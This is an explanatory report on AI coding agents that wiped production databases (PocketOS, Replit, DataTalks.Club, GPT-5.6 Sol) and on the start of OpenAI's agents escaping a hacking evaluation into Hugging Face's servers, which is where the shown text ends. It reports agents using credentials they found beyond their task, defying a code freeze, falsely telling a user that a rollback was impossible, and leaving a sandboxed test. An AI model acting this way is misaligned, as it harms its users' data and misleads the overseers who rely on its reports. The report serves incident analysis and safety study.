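# The AI agent incidents cited in Wizard Watcher's audit-trail launch

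## What did Wizard Watcher announce, and what is an AI agent?

In November 2026, Wizard Watcher launched a product that keeps an audit trail of what AI agents do. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. An audit trail is an ordered record of who or what took each action, when and under whose authority. In its launch release, the company justified the need for one by citing agents that had wiped databases and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The release's own list of incidents has not been checked, so it is unclear which deletions Wizard Watcher meant.

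Whether a record would have helped depends partly on how an agent gets the power to delete a database. How it gets that power is easiest to see in a job where nothing goes wrong.

### How an agent does a job

A language model on its own only produces text, so it can write a database query but cannot run it. An agent combines the model with an ordinary program that can run things, which developers call a harness. The harness sends the model the user's goal and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and inputs. When the model outputs a correctly formatted request to use a tool, known as a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

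Suppose the owner of a small online shop notices that some customers never got a confirmation e-mail. She opens a coding agent on her laptop and types the goal: find out why, and fix it. The agent's first tool call searches the shop's code for the part that sends confirmations, and the result is a file name. Its next call opens the file. The code there refuses any e-mail address that ends in a stray space, which phone keyboards like to add. That looks like the cause, but the code can't show how many customers it affected, so the agent queries the shop's database:

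`SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE email LIKE '% ' AND confirmation_sent = false;`

The answer is 31. The agent then edits the code so that it strips the space, and runs the shop's automatic tests. One test fails because it still checks that the shop refuses such an address. The agent rewrites that test, runs them all again, and sends the owner a short message about the cause, the fix and the 31 orders.

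The agent generated those steps as it worked, so the owner could not have read them beforehand, as she could with a conventional script. The list of steps survives only if something records it. She asked for a repair to her e-mails and also got a changed test, which she may or may not have wanted. If the agent's final message omitted that change, she would need a record of the tool calls, or a comparison of the files before and after, to find out.

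Real coding agents can do about this much, and often more. *Codenotary launches AgentMon Start for small businesses* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes development environments where agents open files, change code, call tools and outside services, and make many decisions with little human involvement.

### Where the permissions come from

The harness could run the query for the 31 orders because it had a credential for the database, meaning a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. In the shop's case, this was a password in a configuration file in the project folder, where the shop's own software reads it. It could as easily have been a token that another program saved on the laptop when the owner logged in to her hosting company, or a key she pasted into the agent's settings. An agent that runs under her user account can normally read whatever she can read. She may have given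 it access to the database without deciding to, because the folder she gave it access to contained the password.

A database checks whether the credential is valid and whether it permits the command. It does not check whether a person or a program wrote the command, or whether the command serves the user's goal. The query above only reads data. The command `DELETE FROM orders;` would be sent the same way, with the same password, and would delete every order in the table. The password may well permit this, since developers often give an application's login full control over the application's tables.

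This is also how an agent can change a production system, the live system that customers use. Many companies keep a separate copy for testing so that mistakes do no harm, but this protects the live system only to the extent that the credentials are also separate. If one password opens both databases, one wrong word in an address can send an experiment to the live database and ruin the business.

Least privilege, an old rule that addresses this, gives a user or program only the permissions its task needs. With a login that could only read the orders table, the agent could have counted the 31 orders, but the deletion would have failed. Someone has to create the narrower login and work out what the task needs, which is awkward when the agent picks its own steps. An agent with tight permissions also stops more often to ask for help. As a compromise, some harnesses wait for a person's approval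 before they carry out certain tool calls, which works as long as the person reads what they are approving.

### Sandboxes, evaluations and records

A developer can also limit the damage by running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. The shop's owner could have given the agent a copy of her code and a database of invented orders, with no internet connection. AI companies often use sandboxes for evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A test of hacking skill, for example, requires the model to try to hack something, and the sandbox is meant to confine those attempts to a practice target.

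Agents usually leave a transcript, a stored record of the run that includes its messages, its tool calls and sometimes the model's written reasoning. For the shop, this would hold everything from the typed goal to the closing message. A transcript is very useful for working out what happened, but it is weak evidence because it may be just a file on the owner's laptop. Both she and the agent could edit it, since the agent runs under her account.

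An audit trail is supposed to be more reliable than that. IETF's *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (2026), an internet standards draft labeled a work in progress, sets out what evidence of an agent's actions would need. The record has to be complete, meaning that any gap would show, and software has to capture each action as it happens rather than reconstruct it later. The record also has to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. Designs commonly achieve this by chaining together short fingerprints of the entries. Finally, an outsider has to be able to verify the record without depending on the agent's operator. This last requirement is the hardest for an ordinary transcript to meet, because the operator usually keeps it.

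None of these requirements concerns stopping an action. They concern what somebody can prove once it is over.

### Two kinds of incident

Wizard Watcher's claim joined two sorts of event that have little in common besides the word "agent".

In one kind of incident, an agent destroys its own user's data while doing a job. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the startup PocketOS's production database during a routine task in April 2026. In the other kind, an agent breaks into another company's systems. *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 20 July that Hugging Face had confirmed an attack by an AI agent.

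When an agent wipes its own user's database, the user is a victim, possibly along with their customers. The user chose to run the agent and could have chosen what it could access. If the agent's credential permits deletion, the deletion looks like any other authorised command, and a security system that watches for intruders would find none. The user can also keep whatever record they like of the agent's tool calls, because the calls start on the user's side.

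A company has none of these advantages when someone else's agent breaks into its systems. It did not choose to run the agent, cannot narrow the agent's permissions, and does not hold the transcript. It has only its own server logs, which record incoming requests and how its machines responded, but not the agent's goal or the tool calls that failed before reaching the network. Whoever ran the agent holds the fuller record, if one exists, and the company has to ask for it.

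The advice to keep an audit trail therefore applies to different people in the two cases. A shop owner who buys a monitoring product gets a record of her own agents. In a break-in, the record that matters most is the one kept by the attacking agent's operator, and the victim has no say in whether it exists. A launch release that cites both kinds of incident in support of one product leaves the buyer to work out this difference.

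### The market in 2026

Many companies launched similar products in 2026. On 15 September, *Airrived launches observability for enterprise AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on a feature that follows an agent from the data it takes in to the actions that result. The feature aims to show large companies who owns each agent, what permissions it has and what it costs. Codenotary's AgentMon Start followed on 14 October for small and mid-sized businesses with no dedicated security team. It starts at $15 per user per month, keeps audit records and tracks agents' behaviour and spending.

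Other companies took slightly different approaches. On 17 September, Arcjet (2026) announced what it calls agent runtime security, which Riley (2026) covered the same day in *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production*. In October, Gillin's *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents* (2026) covered a company focused on what passes between agents. Free tools are also available. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* (2026) listed 13 tools as of 9 November, ten of them open source or with an open-source edition. One of these, Beacon, records a coding agent's prompts, responses, tool calls, commands, file edits and approvals.

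A product described as "monitoring" or "observability" may only record what an AI agent does, or it may also be able to block the agent's actions. Agentmetry, another tool in the same index, keeps an audit trail, flags risky sequences of actions and can optionally block a tool call before it runs. That option matters most when an agent is about to delete a database. The reported description of Wizard Watcher's product covers recording.

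The sellers have a commercial interest in how people describe these incidents, as the response to the Hugging Face attack shows. SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026) reported that by early August the security industry was debating what controls agents need. In September the chipmaker Nvidia launched a platform that combines software for keeping agents within set boundaries with a watchdog on separate hardware. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026), Nvidia said the platform could have prevented the attack.

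Kuan, who develops and controls Halo-record, an open-source format for agent audit trails, drew a different lesson from the same event. Kuan told Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, that the intrusion involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days. By Kuan's account, Hugging Face said its staff could not practically piece the actions together without software, and it recovered only part of the agent's logs. Zorz correctly calculates that a person reading one action per minute would need twelve days without a break to read them all. This is a fair argument for records that a machine can search, but it has no bearing on whether a record would have kept the agent out. Kuan also acknowledged to Zorz that most adopters so far were engineers and security researchers trying the format out, and that pressure from standards and insurers was only beginning.

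Nvidia sells containment and presented the attack as a failure of containment, while Kuan promotes a record format and pointed to the missing logs. Both may be right about the problem they emphasized. But a vendor has little reason to discuss causes that its product does not address, such as a password left in a project folder. Accounts from the companies involved and from independent investigators are a better guide to those causes than any launch release.

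## How did a coding agent delete PocketOS's database?

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026), a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a company that rents out servers and storage, hosted the database.

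The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day. On the Tuesday, Railway's employee Abdelwahab gave the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts mostly agree on how the deletion happened. Both men had a stake in how they described it, since Crane had angry customers and Railway's other customers were reading.

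### From a routine task to a deleted volume

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, the company's test copy of its system. It encountered what Crane calls a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. A volume is a block of storage that keeps its contents when a program restarts, which is why databases are normally stored on one.

Deleting a test database can be a sensible way to fix a mismatch, because some databases store their passwords with their data. Creating a fresh database can then clear the mismatch, and nobody loses anything when the old one was only a test copy. Crane does not describe the mismatch in enough detail to show whether this was such a case.

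The agent needed a credential to delete the volume. In a file unrelated to its task, it found a token for Railway's API, which programs use to control Railway's services. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its own services. According to Crane, nobody at PocketOS knew that the token could also delete storage. Abdelwahab confirms that it had Railway's broadest scope, which covers everything in the customer's account.

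The two accounts conflict on whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful, and that users had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that already existed, including a single-project token that users can limit to one environment, such as staging. Both have a point. Railway's tokens differ in how much of an account they cover, but Abdelwahab describes none that would let its holder change web addresses without also being able to delete volumes. He also concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

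The agent deleted the volume with one web request, which contained the token, the operation name `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. The request contained no reference to staging or production. Railway's server accepted the token and ran the command. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

It is still unclear how the ID of a production volume got into that request. The agent's later explanation mentions a failure to check whether the ID was "shared across environments". PocketOS's test and live systems may have used the same volume, or they may have had separate volumes and the agent picked the wrong one. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab settles this. The answer matters for the argument about tokens because, if both systems used one volume, a token limited to staging might still have deleted it.

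### The backups and the lost weekend

Deleting the volume also deleted PocketOS's backups at Railway. Crane blames the design, which kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. Railway said in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old.

Railway's account of this part differs. Abdelwahab says the request triggered a cascading delete, which also removes whatever depends on the deleted item, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" off-site for every customer, including those who have not set up their own. He does not say which copy the recovered data came from.

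Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday. Crane told ABC that Cooper had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper gave the same figure, counted from when his team connected with Crane. This is hard to reconcile with Cooper's reply on the Friday, unless the 30 minutes are counted from a later, direct conversation.

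The "30 hours" in headlines is therefore how long the problem had lasted when Crane started writing, not the length of the outage. PocketOS was without its current data for about two days. For part of that time, its customers could work from the three-month-old copy, which had large gaps.

On Saturday, people turned up to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane says he spent the day helping the firms piece bookings together from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, although the payment processor Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected fixing that alone to take weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), the data was later recovered, apparently in full, which should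 have spared him most of that work.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of accident. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway's web page for managing services, had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab shows that the same code could do either, depending on whether the request asked for a delay.

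Another customer had lost a volume the same way eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes sending the same `volumeDelete` command on 13 April to resolve a conflict between two volumes, and deleting the one with the production data. The post doesn't mention an agent, so a person can evidently make this mistake too. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. The reply doesn't mention the off-site disaster backups.

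Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway changed the API so that deletions sent through it also wait 48 hours, as does the removal of backups. The delay proved useful in August, when egartei5 asked Railway, in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, to cancel an accidental deletion. The automatic reply said that the data were still intact and that a restore link had been emailed to the administrator.

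A delay is a better safeguard against agents than the confirmation step that Crane complained was missing. Several programmers on Hacker News pointed out that an agent trying to delete something would confirm the deletion itself, or send a second request if the API required two. Crane's proposal addresses this by requiring a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one by text message. A delay needs no such channel, but someone must notice the deletion in time, and the delay fails if the agent's credential can also make the deletion final. PocketOS noticed within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been ample.

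If an agent slowly corrupts records, or deletes them at the start of a long holiday, the damage may go unnoticed until after a two-day window has closed, and then only a backup will help. The backup has to be separate enough that no single credential can delete both it and the original. Keeping it on another disk is not enough. Administrators have a traditional rule for keeping backups separate, called 3-2-1: three copies, on two kinds of storage, with one of them somewhere else.

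Railway's off-site disaster backups may be what saved PocketOS. But Crane could not restore them himself, or even find out whether they would work, so he had to wait for Railway. If he had kept a nightly copy with a different company, he would have lost at most a day of bookings.

### What the agent wrote afterwards

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it began its answer by quoting "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" and said it had guessed. It said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking the ID or reading Railway's documentation, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. It added, "I violated every principle I was given." Gizmodo noted that the quoted rules were apparently instructions the agent had received. Crane called the answer a confession and treated it as proof of what went wrong.

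The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model has no private memory of its earlier steps to consult. When Crane asked his question, the harness would have sent the model the stored conversation with the question added at the end, and the model generated a plausible continuation. The conversation included an order not to guess, the command that deleted the database and a demand for an explanation, so an apology for guessing was likely to follow whatever computation had produced the command. The wording of a question can also affect the answer, and Crane does not give the wording of his.

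Some of the answer can still be checked. The tool calls in the transcript would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, but not whether it guessed. Crane published the deletion command and the confession without the steps that led up to them.

Some commenters on Hacker News defended the agent's explanation, correctly noting that many models write out their reasoning before they act and that a later answer can draw on that text if it stays in the session. But the original reasoning would then be better evidence than a summary written in response to criticism. Another commenter brought up Roger Sperry's experiments, in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated made up reasons for things they had done. That is a reason to be careful with human explanations, but it doesn't make the agent's explanation more reliable.

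The agent also confessed to breaking a rule that did not cover what it did. The rule it quoted against destructive actions concerns commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which sells access controls, accepted the confession. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, he said that the agent had "bypassed explicit rules" and called the incident an access control failure. He was right about access control, but the token's permissions, which Railway confirmed, are enough to show that without the confession.

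### Who was responsible?

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off the question of the model. Most of Hacker News blamed Crane.

The case against the model is that it used a credential nobody had given it for the task and did something nobody had asked for. Most people would blame a contractor who did the same with a key found in a drawer. In the model's defense, one Hacker News commenter argued that prompting can't rule out a destructive command, so anyone who relies on written instructions alone should expect one eventually. Leib asked Anthropic and Cursor for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either that week.

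Cursor arguably promised safeguards beyond instructions to the agent. Crane quotes its documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production systems. He also points to its plan mode, which is supposed to restrict an agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane later said on X, as quoted by a Hacker News commenter, that the agent was in plan mode when it deleted the volume. If so, Cursor's own control failed, which would be the most serious criticism of the company.

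Other users have reported similar faults. In a thread on Cursor's forum titled *I can't believe this bug is back again*, someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff says the company is tracking cases of agents leaving plan mode unprompted. A reply in *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode* describes a "known issue". Neither thread concerns PocketOS. Crane's original post criticizes plan mode but doesn't say the agent was in it, and the charge remains unproven without the transcript.

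Railway's part is better documented, largely because Railway admitted to much of it. It issued an all-powerful token without a clear warning, and it left the API without the delay it had thought necessary on the dashboard. Cooper's reply to ABC instead emphasized a "rogue customer AI" that had used a fully permissioned token to call an old endpoint (an address where the API accepts requests). The following month, in Latent Space's *Railway* (2026), he said that an agent let loose on production systems without safe copies to work on will destroy the database, calling it "not a matter of if, but when". Railway sells such copies, so he has a reason to say this. But a provider that expects these accidents has more reason to make deletion reversible by default.

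PocketOS kept a powerful, long-lived token in a file that its agent could read. It relied on one provider for both its data and its backups, and had apparently missed the line in the documentation about what happens to the backups. In its outage notice, as a Hacker News commenter quoted it, PocketOS blamed "an infrastructure incident" at a service provider. That is misleading, because Railway's systems carried out a valid request. An account that appears to be Crane's replied to critics on Hacker News that PocketOS had followed Cursor's rules, thought it had protected its keys, and trusted the backups of a widely used company. This amounts to an admission that nobody had checked the keys or the backups, though plenty of small firms could say the same.

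Railway is probably most to blame for how bad the weekend was. It could have made deletions reversible for every customer at once, including those who never read the documentation, and it did so within days once it had to. PocketOS could have protected itself with a narrower token or a second backup, and the token is clearly its own fault if the staging system had its own volume. How much to blame the model or Cursor depends on what the agent did in the minutes before the request, which Crane has not published.

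## Which other databases have AI agents wiped?

Companies lost live databases to coding agents both before and after PocketOS did. In three other cases, the victims publicly described the loss under their own names, and in two of those the company behind the agent responded.

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is a service that builds and hosts software from written requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, tested its AI agent by building an app with it, and he posted about his progress. Fortune (2025) used those posts to reconstruct what happened next.

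Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent was not to change anything in production. On 18 July he posted that it had deleted the live database anyway. The deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorization. He also accused it of making up data, according to a Register article that is now the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025).

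The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He seems to have believed it, and he had little reason to doubt it, since the agent was part of Replit's own product. But Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quoted, described a rollback that also undoes database changes. The rollback worked, and Lemkin got his data back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. These changes suggest that both safeguards had been missing. While working on the app, the agent could write to the live database, and the freeze existed only as text in its conversation, so no other software enforced it.

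### DataTalks.Club and the old state file

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which founder Alexey Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, gives the fullest account of how this data was lost.

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes all of them.

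Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing servers as if they did not exist and began building a second set. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process, and told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform folder, including the state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He did not notice that the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform.

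The agent then said it would switch to `terraform destroy` because that would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one at a time. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent run the command. It deleted the database, the network and the servers. AWS deleted the automatic nightly snapshots along with the database.

Fortune (2026) said the root cause was a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that explains only the duplicates, not the deletion. With the new state file, `terraform destroy` would have removed only the duplicates. It became dangerous to the course platform when the correct state file arrived from the old computer.

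Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan around midnight, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS staff found a snapshot he could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Without the snapshot, he would have permanently lost the records of older courses.

Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He calls the incident his own fault and no longer lets an agent run Terraform commands. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out that he teaches Terraform in his courses, so inexperience is a poor explanation. He was watching the agent and found its proposal sensible. He would have had to check which state file was in place to catch the error, and nothing in the agent's message gave him a reason to look.

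### GPT-5.6 and the wrong test address

On 13 July 2026, four days after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, Brazilian developer Bruno Lemos asked the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, to generate seed data, invented records to fill a database for testing on his own machine. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the agent ran the project's test suite and then a cleanup that executed `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`, which empties the users table and every table that refers to it.

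Test suites routinely empty their tables so that each run starts clean, but the test address in Lemos's project pointed to his production database. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes a screenshot in which the agent reported that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". The incident entry does not record whether Lemos recovered the data.

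*Directory Change Triggered Failure*, from it-daily, quotes Lemos as writing that this had never happened to him with any other model. That may be true, but a person who ran the same tests with the same address would also have emptied the tables. The agent was partly at fault because it went beyond a request for sample data and didn't check where the tests would run. Lemos had also given it full-access mode, which lets it act on the computer without a sandbox.

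Two other users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files from their computers around the same time. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost everything on his Mac. Joey Kudish said the agent finished his task correctly and then started a cleanup he had not asked for. He recovered his files from backups.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, responded in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. He said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files, most commonly from people in full-access mode with no sandbox. The model would try to redefine `$HOME`, which stores the location of a user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, but would then delete the personal folder by mistake. OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and promised extra safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given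 full access*.

Sottiaux's explanation could fit Shumer's case but does not fit Lemos's, where the problem was a database address. It-daily's report conflates the two cases. Fixing the `$HOME` error would not have protected Lemos's database.

### The causes compared

The same four causes keep coming up, usually in combination. PocketOS is in the table for comparison.

| Case | Excessive permissions | Test and production confused | Instruction ignored | Human approval without checking |
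|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent could write to the live database | Yes, no separation between them | Yes, the code freeze | No |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Agent could delete the whole platform | Yes, duplicates and live servers | Partly: told to delete only duplicates | Yes |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Token covered the entire account | Yes, during a staging task | Disputed | No |
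| Lemos, July 2026 | Full-access mode | Yes, test address led to live data | None reported | Given in advance, through full-access mode |

The permissions column is less informative than it seems, because only an agent with the power to delete a database could appear in the table. The confusion between test and production systems is more informative. In the three cases from 2026, the agent was cleaning up something that was supposed to be disposable, and its command was reasonable for the system it was meant to be working on.

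Only Replit's agent clearly broke an order covering what it did, although most of the headlines were about disobedience. Claude Code was trying to carry out Grigorev's instruction when it deleted his platform. A more obedient model might have helped Lemkin, but it would not obviously have helped Grigorev or Lemos, who needed an agent that checked what it was about to delete.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compared the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases and noted that each time, a layer the agent couldn't reach saved the data. These owners may have been luckier than most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 207 reported incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Of the cases where the report made clear whether the owner could recover the data, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all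 of it.

### What incident databases count

Four cases in a year could mean that agents rarely wipe databases or that few owners disclose it when it happens. Public incident databases are the obvious place to check, but their counts depend heavily on their rules for which incidents to include.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, explains that the database accepts alleged harms and near misses, but only if somebody has reported them publicly. It therefore omits losses that companies keep private, even proven ones. The database also groups cases with the same cause, harm and AI system under the first one reported, so if ten more developers lost their data exactly as Lemos did, the number of incidents might not change.

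The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs another monitor, which labels incidents from news articles and publishes AI-written summaries. Its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) counts the July deletions as one incident, while the AI Incident Database has separate entries for Lemos and Shumer.

Whether a case becomes public depends on who suffers it. Lemkin and Grigorev both had an audience before they lost anything, and Shumer's post about his Mac drew 4.5 million views. A bank that restores a database overnight has good reason to keep quiet. The programmer Herb Sutter wrote in *Poll* that he regularly hears from companies whose agents have unexpectedly deleted production data, among other mishaps, and he asked readers whether they had seen such harm. Such a poll can show that unreported cases exist, but not how common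 they are, because people with a story to tell are more likely to answer.

The most careful count so far is *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), by Kumar, HN and colleagues at the software company Anaconda. They searched 17 types of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. In 92 of these, an agent failed without an attacker provoking it, and 87 of those failures did real harm. Most of the other records concern attacks, or weaknesses that researchers found before anyone exploited them.

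Kumar and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as a failure rate. They found real harm in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI system had itself acted. One security blog supplied 75 of those records, none of which involved real harm, so a single blog's output can shift the figure by several points without any change in how safe the agents are. Excluding the ten most prolific sources raises the share to 40%.

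The registry has too few relevant records to show whether requiring human approval prevents harm. Real harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems, compared with 8% for systems that ask a person for approval. But almost all the records in the approval group describe weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, which seldom involve real victims. The group includes only one failure without an attacker and one case from the wild.

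Two security companies that sell protection against AI risks have published their own counts. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* started with more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 relevant cases between September 2023 and May 2026. Cyera says that in 188 of them an AI system directly harmed an organization with no outside attacker involved. In a DEV Community post, Cyera describes the same 188 as the cases that "hit production", which is a different criterion. Adversa AI counted nine documented cases in fourteen months, but it included only those in which coding agents had destroyed data. It attributed perhaps half of them to users who had switched off the safeguards.

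### Why the counts give no rate

Incident lists can't be used to calculate how often AI agents wipe databases, because they include only some of the losses and don't count all the runs that could have caused one. Suppose the registry's 92 failures without an attacker were the only such failures in the world. The failure rate would be about one in 11,000 if there had been a million runs, and about one in 11 million if there had been a billion. A user might reasonably accept the lower risk but not the higher one.

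For the same reason, a rise in reports does not show that agents are becoming more dangerous. People may be using them more, or journalists may be more interested in them. Agent makers could count the runs on their own servers, but they would still have to find out which runs ended badly, and the damage often happens on a customer's machine.

The percentages in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* have the same limit. Deletions made up 39% of its cases and overwriting 44%, but the paper covers only known incidents. It is more useful on what agents do afterwards. Where a report described the agent's reaction, 68% carried on as if nothing had happened. Another 21% apologized, so the apology Crane received from the PocketOS agent was not the usual reaction. The remaining 11% made false claims about the outcome, so Lemkin's experience with the rollback was not unique.

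### Rates from the laboratory

In laboratory tests, unlike in real incidents, the total number of runs is known. Kaya and colleagues, who make a database tool called LibreDB Studio, gave six small language models free access to an invented online shop and ran 9,468 trials across nine kinds of database. Most tasks contained a trap that the prompt did not mention. One told the agent to clean up staging when it could also easily access production. Another asked it to tidy production by removing everything that was not on a list, which omitted the backup.

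With the databases in their standard setup, the share of trials that ended in permanent loss of protected data ranged from zero on Apache Cassandra to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra did well because it takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. The share varied about as much by model, from 3.0% to 16.8%.

These percentages overstate the loss of original data, because in 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, the agent had destroyed only the backup copy of the orders table. When Kaya and colleagues counted only original data, the highest figure was 11%, on a database called Valkey, and none of the others exceeded 7%. They recounted after seeing the results, so this is weaker evidence than the analysis they had registered in advance. They also cleared MySQL's change log before each trial, which removed a record that a real company might have used to rebuild its data.

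Some of the failures closely resemble the public cases. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials that ended in data loss, the agent emptied production when it meant to empty staging. The experimenters had put the production data in the database that every new connection opens by default, and the agent had not switched to the staging database. In another part of the study, with tighter permissions, agents found an administrator's password that the experimenters had planted and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had denied them a request. The PocketOS agent used the token it found in much the same way.

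None of this shows how likely an agent is to destroy data in ordinary work. Kaya and colleagues chose tasks in which something could go wrong, and used models small enough to run on local hardware, which are much weaker than the ones Lemos and Grigorev used. A stronger model might notice more traps, though size alone may not help. In SABER, a test of coding agents that Kaya and colleagues cite, every model took harmful actions at a rate above 54%, with little difference between small models and very large ones. Loss rates in Kaya and colleagues' own trials were lower, probably more because of differences in the tasks and the definition of harm than differences in the agents.

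OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring real work. OpenAI took sessions in which its own staff had used coding agents, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 each continue them from the same point. Another program simulated the responses of the files and tools, so no real data was at risk, and an automated monitor graded the results for misbehavior. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved more often than GPT-5.5 at the second-highest level of severity, which covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI says the absolute rates remained low.

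In one case from real internal use, a user authorized an agent to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a shared server. The agent could not find them under the names it was given, so it wiped three others without asking, possibly along with unsaved work. OpenAI published this case the day it released the model, four days before Lemos lost his database, and advised users to supervise the agent on long tasks.

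The method has weaknesses. When OpenAI asked a model to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it chose wrongly 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulations were perfect. OpenAI's staff also tend to run the model at its highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI suspects make it more persistent and so more likely to overstep. Customers who use lower settings may therefore face a smaller risk, unless they have a test address that leads to production, as Lemos did.

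## What happened at Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and did not know that the agents had gone outside the test.

Both companies and an outside team have published detailed accounts. The outside team's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines the attack for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment, and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates the team could cover and had the right to redact its text, though the team says it marked any redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

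### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and use security flaws. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with serious hacking, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

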